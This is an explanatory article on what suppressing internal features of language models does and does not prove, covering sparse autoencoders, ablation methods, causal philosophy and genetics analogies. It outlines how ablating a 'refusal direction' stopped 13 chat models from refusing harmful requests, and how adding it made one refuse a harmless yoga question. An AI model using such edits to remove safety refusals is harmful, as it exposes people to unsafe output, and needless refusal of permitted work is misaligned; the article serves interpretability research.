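# What successful feature suppression does and does not prove about a model behavior

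## What does it mean to suppress a feature in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, suppress a feature by picking an internal signal that seems to stand for a concept and lowering or removing it while the model runs. They then watch what the model writes. If a behavior disappears, they often conclude that the model normally uses that signal to produce the behavior. The strength of this conclusion depends on what they removed and what they put in its place.

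### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position on its own. Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer computes

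x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a shared communication channel because every component reads from and writes to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. This arrangement is convenient for experimenters because a change to the stream at one layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

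### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that researchers take to represent a concept. Real streams hold thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the stream at some position is x = (4, 2, 1) and the feature is the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product measures how much of the feature is present: x·d = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 4.

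Individual neurons, the units that make up the network, are an unreliable place to look for concepts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) attribute this to the model having more features to encode than it has neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store the extra features as directions that overlap somewhat.

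Researchers find such directions in two main ways. They can choose a concept first and compare the model's activity on inputs with and without it, as in the refusal experiment below. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder of an SAE computes an activity for each feature i,

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i),

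where w_i and b_i are learned numbers and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, usually with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i.

Training penalizes both the gap between x and x̂ and the total feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. The remainder, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the decoder fails to reproduce.

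A toy SAE with b = 0 has three features. The first uses d from above as both its direction and its encoder weights, and has a bias of −1, so its activity on x is 4 − 1 = 3. The second has the direction (1, 0, 0) and a bias of −2, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The third has the direction (0, 0, 1) and a bias of −2, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so it is inactive. The decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 0) = (3.8, 2.4, 0), and the remainder is (0.2, −0.4, 1). No active feature accounts for the third coordinate of x, so all of it is in the remainder.

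In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to about a third unexplained. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. For 82% of the features in the smallest SAE, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most of these features did not correspond to single neurons. Zhao warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the definitive list of a model's concepts. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, for instance, reconstruction alone gives no reliable way to separate them.

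### The kinds of edit

Ablation means replacing a value with another one. An experimenter can overwrite the whole output of a component, such as an attention head, or only the part of the stream that lies along one direction. For a unit vector d, the second kind of replacement has the general form

x' = x + (c − x·d)d,

where c is the new value. Setting c to zero gives directional ablation, x' = x − (x·d)d. In the example, x' = (4, 2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, −1.2, 1). The dot product of this vector with d is zero, and everything at right angles to d is as it was.

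Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activity of zero has no special meaning in a network, even though it seems a natural way to represent an absent feature. They consider the mean slightly more principled. Mean ablation sets c to the feature's average over a reference set of inputs. If the feature has the values 0 and 3 on a reference set of two inputs, then c = 1.5 and x' = (2.5, 0, 1). Resample ablation instead takes c from one reference input at a time, which here gives either (1.6, −1.2, 1) or (3.4, 1.2, 1), and the experimenter averages the resulting behavior over many draws.

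Mean ablation and resampling sound alike, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts an average activity, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate ablations. Suppose that a behavior occurs whenever a feature exceeds 2, the feature's mean is 1.5, and half of the resampled values exceed 2. The behavior then never occurs under mean ablation but occurs half the time under resampling. An experimenter could accurately report either complete or partial suppression for the same feature in the same model, depending on the method.

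The reference set also matters because mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across it and preserve whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. If both reference inputs had carried the value 4, neither edit would have changed x. This selectivity is often useful because it preserves general abilities such as grammar and keeps the model closer to its usual activity than replacing values with zeros does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, reports that results depend on the replacement value and the reference set, but that researchers often leave both implicit. With directional ablation, the edited vector is not guaranteed to land anywhere meaningful, according to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024),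 and in at least one model the edit led to nonsense output.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction and leaves the existing value in the sum:

x' = x + a·d.

A positive a strengthens the feature and a negative a suppresses it. With a = −6, the example becomes (0.4, −2.8, 1), and its value along d falls from 4 to −2. The final value depends on the starting value, so the same a would take an input from 1 to −5. Ablation to a fixed c instead gives every input the same value along d.

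Clamping is the corresponding edit for an SAE feature. As Templeton and colleagues describe it, the experimenter splits the stream into reconstruction and remainder, sets one feature's activity to a chosen value, recomputes the reconstruction, and adds back the unchanged remainder. Setting the activity to zero is equivalent to subtracting f_i d_i from the stream. SAE ablation takes this form in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and, in other notation, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Clamping the first toy feature to zero gives (4, 2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, −0.4, 1).

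This vector still has a value of 1 along d, whereas directional ablation with the same d left a value of 0. The second feature contributes 1.2 because its direction overlaps with d, and the remainder contributes −0.2. "We removed the feature" can therefore describe two different interventions, which is why *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes a representation from the edit applied to it.

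Researchers can also clamp a feature to a negative value. Templeton and colleagues took a feature that responds to errors in computer code and set it to minus five times its maximum. Given a program with a misspelled variable name, the model then predicted the output that the program would have produced without the mistake. Because the ReLU in the encoder never yields a negative activity, a negative value always lies outside the feature's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

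### The refusal direction

Chat models learn during training to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how this refusal appears in the residual stream. Much later work on suppression starts from their result. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged the stream over each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. For example, in three dimensions, a harmful average of (2, 3.5, 1) and a harmless average of (0.5, 1.5, 1) would differ by r = (1.5, 2, 0). Dividing r by its length, 2.5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the d of the earlier examples. The harmful average has the value 4 along d, and the harmless average has the value 1.5.

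In a real model, each layer and token position yields its own difference. The team chose among these candidates on a separate set of instructions, partly by how well each one stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added. The chosen direction had therefore already passed one suppression test before the main experiment, which tested whether the effect carried over to new instructions.

Directional ablation at every layer and token position made 13 openly available chat models refuse harmful instructions less often and produce unsafe answers. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Without any edit, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. The team measured refusal by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model to judge whether each answer was safe. In the opposite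 experiment, the team added the same direction, r, at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They named it the "refusal direction" for its effect when edited, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. They also present their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract such a direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have since found several refusal directions with a large shared component.

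### From association to mechanism

Results like these can support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the feature is associated with the behavior, for example that its value is higher on requests the model refuses. Showing this doesn't require editing the feature, and it can be true even if the feature is a by-product that no later part of the model uses.

Control is the claim that editing the feature changes the behavior. A successful suppression shows this directly for the edit and inputs tested.

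The next two claims concern the unedited model. Use is the claim that the model depends on the feature's natural value to produce the behavior. Sufficiency is the claim that giving the feature that value produces the behavior on a matched input where the feature lacks that value. Che and Li measure both by moving naturally occurring values between matched inputs. Neither claim implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If either of two signals can trigger a behavior, each is sufficient, but removing only one changes nothing. If the behavior requires both signals, removing either one stops it, but supplying only one does not produce it.

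The strongest claim is about mechanism, the chain of causes by which the unedited model turns an input into the behavior. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use a definition from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. Zhao adds that a mechanistic explanation has to identify particular components or features, show how they fit together into a circuit, predict new cases and hold up under interventions. For refusal, a direction is at best one part of such an explanation, which would also have to cover which components respond to a harmful request, how they write to the stream, and how later components turn the result into the words of a refusal.

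*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" to set out which claims different kinds of evidence support. The rungs are observation, intervention and the counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In the paper's worked example, which is also about refusal, an intervention can show that editing a particular place in the model changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this place is *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will have the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

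By this standard, the two experiments of Arditi and colleagues establish control, in both directions and across many models. The ablation alone does not fully support their use of the word "necessary", because it sets the value along d to zero, and ordinary harmless requests may not produce that value. In the three-dimensional example, those requests average 1.5. The addition experiment comes closer to testing sufficiency, because adding r moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one, from 1.5 to 4, at the layer and token position that r came from. However, the team added r at all token positions, including those where the natural difference between harmful and harmless requests may have been different.

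### The comparison with genetics

Geneticists were disabling genes to learn what they do long before AI researchers began suppressing features. They look for a resulting change in a phenotype, which is an observable trait such as eye color or drug resistance. A knockout disables the gene permanently, in the DNA. A knockdown leaves the DNA intact and temporarily reduces the gene's product, often by destroying the RNA copies from which the cell would make a protein. Feature suppression relies on the same reasoning, with a feature in place of the gene and a behavior in place of the phenotype, and it can go wrong in similar ways. In genetics, the tool may affect other genes, another gene may compensate for the disabled one, or the gene may affect many traits at once. Geneticists have had decades to find these errors and devise controls for them.

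A textbook case is the fruit fly gene *white*. Flies normally have red eyes, but flies without a working copy of the gene have white ones. The gene encodes part of a transporter that carries the raw materials for pigment into cells, rather than the pigment itself. Removing the gene showed that eye color depends on it, but other experiments were needed to find out how.

Most feature edits are temporary, like a gene knockdown, and the model returns to its old behavior as soon as the experimenter removes the edit. Unlike a biologist, the experimenter can also run exactly the same input through the same model twice, once with the feature and once without it.

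## What follows when the behavior stops?

Two runs of a model on the same input, one with a feature suppressed, differ only in the edit and its effects. If the model refuses only in the unedited run, then its refusal on that input depended on what the edit changed. Repeating the comparison over many prompts supports the same conclusion about the refusal rate. These conclusions don't require knowing what the feature represents or how later layers use it.

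### Counterfactual dependence

The philosopher David Lewis precisely defined this kind of dependence in 1973. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event e causally depends on another event c if e would happen with c and would not happen without it. When both events happened, only the second condition needs checking.

There are many ways for c to be absent, so "would not happen without it" needs a rule for choosing among them. Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before c, allows one small violation of the laws of nature to prevent c, and then has events follow the laws again. Suppose Gretta cracked an egg at eight o'clock and ate it for breakfast. If she hadn't cracked it, she wouldn't have eaten it. For her to eat it without having cracked it would take a series of violations, to account for the shell in the bin,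 the egg in the pan and her memory of cracking it.

Ablation at a single layer follows Lewis's rule almost literally. The earlier layers run as usual, the edit overrides the model's computation at one place, and the later layers apply their usual computation to the altered stream. If we instead compare prompts on which the feature happens to be high or low, an earlier signal may have lowered both the feature and the refusal rate on the low prompts, with no effect from the feature itself. Lewis excludes this kind of reasoning from an effect back to its cause, and single-layer ablation excludes it too because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The refusal experiments of Arditi and colleagues fit the rule less closely because they removed the direction at every layer and token position. Their result shows that refusal depends on that whole set of changes, but doesn't isolate the effect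 of any one of them.

Language models usually draw each token at random from a set of probabilities, so an edit may make refusals rare without making them impossible. A later version of Lewis's definition covers this case by counting e as dependent on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. The two events must also be distinct. Saying "hello" does not cause saying "hello" loudly, although nobody can say it loudly without saying it. A feature in the last layer that encodes little more than "the next word is *sorry*" is barely distinct from the refusal, so an experimenter who removes it learns hardly anything about why the model refused.

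For Lewis, dependence is enough for causation but not necessary for it. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees this and holds back. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died anyway because the second would have fired. Philosophers call this preemption. Backup components in real models can produce the same pattern, so a failed suppression doesn't show that a feature was uninvolved. A successful suppression does show that the edit removed some cause of the behavior, but not which of several quite different kinds of cause it removed.

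### Four circuits with the same result

Consider a tiny model that can either refuse a request or comply with it. The model computes a score for each response and gives the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it writes meaningless text. A signal S is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Here are four ways to wire a feature F into this model:

| What F does | F on harmful and harmless requests | Refusal score | Compliance score | Refusal and compliance scores on a harmful request without F |
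|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the deciding information | 1 and 0 | 2F | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Lets another signal through | 1 and 1 | 2FS | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Supports all fluent output | 1 and 1 | 2FS | F | 0 and 0 |
| Holds back the rival response | 1 and 1 | 2S | 3 − 2F | 2 and 3 |

Without any edit, the four circuits behave identically. On a harmful request, the scores are 2 for refusal and 1 for compliance, so the model refuses. On a harmless request, they are 0 and 1, so it complies. Setting F to zero ends refusal in every circuit, so an experimenter who counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" would record complete suppression in all four. But the information circuit is the only one in which F is related to whether a request is harmful.

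Recording F in the unedited model is enough to identify the information circuit, because F is constant in the other three. To confirm this, the experimenter can set F on a harmless request to the value it has on harmful ones. In the information circuit, the refusal score then rises from 0 to 2 and the model refuses. In the other circuits, F already has that value, so nothing changes.

The experimenter can identify the fluency circuit by removing F while the model answers harmless requests. In that circuit, the compliance score falls from 1 to 0, the same as the refusal score, and the model writes nonsense. With any of the other three circuits, the model still complies. Reading the answers the model gives to harmful requests with F removed would also reveal the problem, but only counting refusals would not.

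That leaves the circuit where F is a gate that lets S through and the one where F is a brake that holds back compliance. In both, F is always on, and the model still writes fluent answers without it. Removing the gate lowers the refusal score from 2 to 0, while removing the brake leaves the refusal score at 2 and raises the compliance score from 1 to 3. An experimenter can also distinguish the two circuits by behavior alone, by blocking compliance (setting its score to 0) while F is still missing. The brake circuit then refuses again, because refusal outscores compliance 2 to 0, while in the gate circuit the scores tie at 0 and the model writes nonsense.

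Strengthening F does not reliably show whether F carries information about harm. Suppose the experimenter sets F to 2 on a harmless request. In the gate circuit, the refusal score is 2 × 2 × 0 = 0, and the model still complies. In the brake circuit, the compliance score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, which is below the refusal score of 0, so the model refuses. In the brake circuit, then, removing F stops refusal and increasing F produces it, just as in the information circuit, even though F carries no information about harm.

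The roles can also combine. Let F equal S, fix the refusal score at 2, and keep the compliance score at 3 − 2F. The model then refuses harmful requests by 2 to 1 and complies with harmless ones by 3 to 2. F carries the information that decides the outcome, and it acts by lowering the compliance score. A researcher who had shown that F tracks harm and controls refusal might well conclude, wrongly, that it raises the refusal score.

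### The howling radio

The effect of removing a part may not reveal the part's function. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl when a component is removed, but that doesn't make the component a howl suppressor. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a talk recorded in 2006, he explains that removal leaves "a modified total system" in which each remaining part works under new conditions. Brain researchers had made the same point with cars. *Modeling and Theories of Pathophysiology and Physiology of the Basal Ganglia–Thalamic–Cortical System* credits the British neurologist Francis Walshe with the example of a differential gear that clunks when its teeth are broken, even though the gear's purpose isn't to prevent clunking.

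In Gregory's example, something appears after a removal, whereas in a suppression experiment something usually disappears. But the two often happen together. When refusal stops in the gate circuit, compliance with harmful requests begins because refusal no longer competes with it. F never affected the compliance score, though it would be natural to conclude that F had been restraining compliance.

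Gregory concluded from this that if removing parts of a gadget can't show how it works, the method has little hope with a brain. The four circuits suggest a less sweeping conclusion. Removal helped identify the role of F once the experimenter combined it with recordings, other inputs and a second edit. One removal and one measured output are not enough to infer a component's role.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the one-removal approach on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, but they take part in basic operations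 such as addition, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The pattern of failures would probably not carry over to other games. Jonas and Kording add that the removals could have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. For language models, that favors prompts that differ in only one respect over whole conversations, in which many computations run at once.

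### "Necessary and sufficient" in biology

Biologists commonly call a part "necessary and sufficient" for a process if removing the part stops the process and activating the part starts the process. Arditi and colleagues used the same words for the refusal direction. In neuroscience the phrase owes much to Kupfermann and Weiss's *The command neuron concept* (1978), which proposed defining a command neuron as one that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behavior. By 2018 the phrase appeared in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to the Nature editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018).

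The editorial discussed an attack on the phrase "necessary and sufficient" by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara (2018). In logic, they pointed out, a sufficient condition guarantees its result. A fruit fly's retina cannot develop without the gene *eyeless*, but it also needs other genes, so *eyeless* is not sufficient. They thought the loose usage had done damage. Because so few neurons meet the strict standard, biologists had failed to recognize some command neurons, such as the Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape reflex in fish. They suggested "indispensable and inducing" instead. They also doubted that necessity is very informative. Destroying the neurons that move an animal's legs, for instance, might reduce its aggression merely by making it less energetic.

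*A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defends the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling it prevents the process, and sufficient if increasing its activity causes the process in excess, or where or when it would not normally occur. Calling a gene necessary does not mean that the process could never happen without it under other conditions, and biologists who call a gene sufficient do not suppose that it would work in a test tube of water.

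Anderson and Sternberg answered the worry about trivial necessity by distinguishing permissive causes from instructive ones. A car needs fuel, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one, so fuel is permissive. Pressing the accelerator harder does make it go faster, so the accelerator is instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so only an experiment that adds more can tell them apart. This test distinguishes the toy model's information circuit from its gate, but not from the toy model's brake, which also responds to an increase. An instructive cause therefore doesn't necessarily carry the information.

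In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited* (The Transmitter, 2025), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that a complex behavior needs many conditions that are sufficient only jointly, and that neuroscientists almost never know all of them. They may activate area X and see behavior Y without recording the chemical state of the circuits in between. A slightly different experiment, with those circuits in another state, could then lead to the opposite conclusion about X. Lindsay would rather researchers model the whole process, including how it can change, than label its parts necessary or sufficient. She still values removal experiments as material for such a model.

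The purely verbal part of this dispute matters least for language models, since a reader who knows that "necessary" is short for "refusal fell when we removed the feature on these prompts" will not be misled. But the shorthand is riskier in interpretability than in genetics. Geneticists broadly agree on what it means to disable a gene, whereas removing a feature can mean any of several edits with different results. A claim that a feature is necessary is therefore incomplete without a description of the edit.

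Lindsay's complaint about missing observations applies less to language models, because an experimenter can record every value in the model, both upstream and downstream of the edit. Such access does not amount to understanding, as the microprocessor study illustrates, but it does allow tests that biologists cannot do. Her point that sufficiency is always conditional still applies. The rest of the prompt affects a model roughly as the chemical state affects a brain circuit, so a feature that triggers refusal after one prompt may do nothing after another.

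Anderson and Sternberg remark that in genetics, "necessary and sufficient" normally refers to two experiments on the same gene, whereas neuroscientists often silence and activate a population of neurons. The cells responsible for the first result may not be the ones responsible for the second, so the claim holds only for the population. The refusal experiments have a similar gap because they removed the feature at multiple layers but added it at only one of them. The results don't show that any one place in the model is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

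### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how overdetermination can mislead anyone who looks for causes by editing parts of a network. An effect is overdetermined when several causes produce it at once and each is sufficient on its own. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. Overdetermination differs from preemption, in which a backup cause acts only if the main one fails.

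The same can happen in a network whenever a response levels off. Suppose two features, A₁ and A₂, both have the value 1, and a later feature B equals their sum but can't exceed 1. Removing either one leaves B at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. Mueller imagines one feature for geographical terms and another for political terms that both raise a feature that predicts country names. The two respond to different things, but on a narrow set of questions they could look interchangeable, and ablating them one at a time would reveal neither.

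Substitute causes mostly matter when suppression fails, but they also affect how to interpret a success. If removing feature F ends a behavior, nothing else active at the time was enough to sustain it on the tested prompts. Other prompts may contain a second trigger, and the same edit may have no effect on them. Researchers who test features one at a time and keep those with large effects will therefore tend to collect causes that have no substitute on the chosen prompts.

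Mueller recommends varying the prompts, editing several components together, and editing in both directions, which includes raising a feature on inputs where it is low. Memory research offers an example of what editing in both directions can uncover. Several studies had argued that an animal can retrieve a memory without the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone relying on those studies might have overlooked that the region is sufficient for retrieval. The earlier studies only justified concluding that the region is unnecessary under the conditions tested.

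When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how often overdetermination occurs in large language models. He knew of cases of preemption and much general redundancy, but no confirmed group of components that were each sufficient at the same time. He noted that components' contributions usually add up, so removing one makes at least a measurable difference. Measuring the change in a model's scores is therefore safer than recording only whether it refused.

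The other problem is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe. Lewis defined a cause as the start of any chain of dependent events, so under his 1973 theory the boulder is a cause of the survival. Many people find that hard to accept, and some philosophers reject the assumption that causation is transitive.

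A model could contain the same structure. Suppose feature A detects an insult in the prompt. It pushes the model toward a rude reply but also activates feature B, which reduces rudeness. Let B = A, and let the rudeness of the reply be A − B. When the prompt contains an insult, A and B are both 1 and the reply is polite. Removing B raises rudeness to 1, so politeness depends on B, and B depends on A. But removing A makes both features 0, and the reply is as polite as before. An experimenter who found that B controls politeness and that the insult activates B could not conclude that the insult made the model polite.

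Mueller expects such failures to be common in neural networks, because an early component usually has many routes to the output and few of them pass through any one later component. The exception is a bottleneck that every route passes through, such as the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but something that large is hard to interpret. So each link in a proposed chain needs its own test, and so does the effect of the first component on the last.

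A search that keeps only features with a direct effect on the output will miss those that explain how the important features arise. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number, but had found nothing feeding into it. When he repeated the analysis with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's output, he found the missing stages: features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Suppression experiments aimed only at the final behavior could have overlooked all of these features.

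### Matching the claim to the evidence

Two position papers from 2026 propose reporting rules that address concerns like these. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know and check whether their evidence determines it. Often the evidence fits a set of explanations, which they call an equivalence class. The four toy circuits form such a class if the only experiment is removing F on harmful requests. Recording F on harmless requests separates the information circuit from the other three, and each further test divides the class again.

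In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. In typical examples, researchers patched activity from one input into another and then wrote of "the" circuit for a behavior. The figure measures ambiguity more than error. It depends on how the study ranked verbs such as "encodes" by causal strength, and the team acknowledges that many authors may have used these verbs by convention.

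Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, about what a particular input would have produced without the component, and they regard such claims as ones that ordinary interventions largely can't establish. That judgment is open to question. Mueller, a coauthor of that paper, had written in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because experimenters control the whole computation. Both positions are defensible because they concern different questions. Rerunning a prompt with F set to zero shows what the model does on that prompt with F at zero, but not what it would have done "without F", because that phrase doesn't specify which value F should have instead or whether later components may change in response. Joshi and colleagues ask for a causal model that specifies these things, and until someone supplies one, the experiment supports only the narrower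 claim.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability should adopt a norm from econometrics. Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show one, so that critics know what to challenge. A large ablation effect measures what changed, but treating it as evidence for a particular mechanism requires further assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that the edit did not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the behavioral score captures the property of interest. Work with SAEs requires more, including that the dictionary matches the model's own features. In the fluency circuit, the assumption about the score fails because the refusal count falls to zero when the model has lost the ability to write anything.

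They support their case with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five of the ten offered a measure of success, such as an ablation effect, as causal support without distinguishing the two. Only two distinguished them clearly, and both were about how the methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately and one person did the coding, so the counts are weak evidence about the field at large. In a second audit, two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and similar details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on what counts as stating an assumption. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions even if most papers omit them.

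Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text would then list the assumptions and, for each one, give a test or finding that would count against it and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. For example, a paper on a refusal feature might claim that setting the feature to zero at a named layer lowers the refusal rate on a named set of harmful prompts, and that it does so by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. The second claim assumes that the edit did not simply strengthen a competing response. If blocking compliance brought the refusals back while the feature was still at zero, the authors would have to withdraw the second claim but could keep the first.

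## Did the edit change anything besides the feature?

Anyone who claims even that setting a refusal feature to zero lowers the refusal rate is attributing the drop to that feature. But the edit may have changed something else at the same time, and that other change could have caused the drop. Geneticists call this an off-target effect. Such effects have misled them about many genes, including one that became the target of a cancer drug, and they have had to develop controls for them.

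### Reagents that silence the wrong gene

In RNA interference (RNAi), a researcher supplies a cell with short pieces of RNA, about 21 letters long, that match the RNA copies of one gene. The cell then uses them to find and destroy those copies. But a partial match can be enough, because recognition depends largely on a stretch of about seven letters. Only 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of that length exist, so any one of them occurs by chance about once in every 16,000 letters and will appear in the RNA of many genes. Morpholinos are synthetic molecules that bind to a gene's RNA and stop the cell from processing it or making protein from it. They can also bind to the wrong RNA, and some trigger a cell-death response unrelated to their target. Zebrafish researchers have long disputed how many published morpholino results are errors of this kind.

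One standard control is a scrambled reagent, which has the same letters in a different order. If it has no effect, the real reagent's effect isn't due simply to the presence of foreign RNA. But the scrambled reagent has different partial matches from the real one, so researchers can't use it to find which unintended genes the real one silences. They also use several reagents that match different parts of the same gene. Their accidental matches should differ, so if they all produce the same phenotype, silencing the intended gene is the likely cause.

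This reasoning breaks down when researchers choose reagents for their effects, because that choice can favor reagents with the same off-target effect. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2017) cites an RNAi screen for genes that make cells pause before dividing. The 34 strongest candidate reagents all had the off-target effect of lowering Mad2, a protein already known to control that pause.

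### Testing a reagent where its target is missing

A stricter control, the null-background test, is to apply the reagent to an organism with no working copy of the target gene. Any effect it still has must be off-target.

*Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* (Scanlan and Robin, 2024) used RNAi on a fruit fly gene called *pkm*. Flies with large deletions in *pkm* developed normally, yet three RNAi constructs against the gene all harmed flies when the researchers made the knockdown as strong as they could. Some flies died before adulthood, while others emerged, fell into their food and drowned. By the usual standard, getting harmful effects from three constructs would count as confirmation that flies need *pkm*.

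The constructs might all have had off-target effects, or the mutants might have adjusted the activity of other genes to make up for the missing one (genetic compensation). To find out which, Scanlan and Robin applied the most harmful construct to flies that already lacked *pkm*. The construct should do no harm if the mutants were compensating, because it would have nothing left to remove, but as much harm as before if its effects were off-target.

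The construct was about as harmful with *pkm* missing as with it present. The odds ratios for two mutant lines were 1.67 (97.5% confidence interval 0.94 to 3.0) and 1.02 (0.54 to 1.91), where 1 means no difference. This is strong evidence for an off-target effect, though the first interval does not rule out a partial contribution from *pkm*. Only the sons in this experiment lacked the gene completely, because it is on the X chromosome and daughters received a working copy from their father. This makes a small contribution harder to detect.

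### The MELK case

Many tumors produce large amounts of a protein called MELK. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* counts 33 articles that implicated it as a target for treatment. RNAi against MELK slowed the growth of cancer cells, and so did OTS167, a drug designed to inhibit the protein. Four clinical trials of the drug followed.

Lin and colleagues disabled the MELK gene with CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a site specified by a guide RNA and leaves mutations there. They used seven guides for MELK and, as controls, three for Rosa26, a stretch of DNA that cells can do without. Melanoma cells with the MELK guides doubled every 16.8 hours on average, compared with 16.9 hours for the controls. The team then mixed edited and unedited cells in 13 cancer cell lines and tracked whether the edited ones died out. In seven breast cancer lines, guides for two genes that cells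 need to copy DNA reduced the share of edited cells 5- to 100-fold, so the experiment could detect an essential gene. No MELK guide reduced the share more than 2.5-fold.

The Rosa26 guides also typically caused a 1.2- to 2-fold reduction, perhaps because repeated DNA cuts slow cells. In six of the seven lines, at least one Rosa26 guide had a larger effect than every MELK guide. Without a control that did the same kind of damage elsewhere, the small losses from the MELK guides could have been mistaken for evidence that the cells needed MELK.

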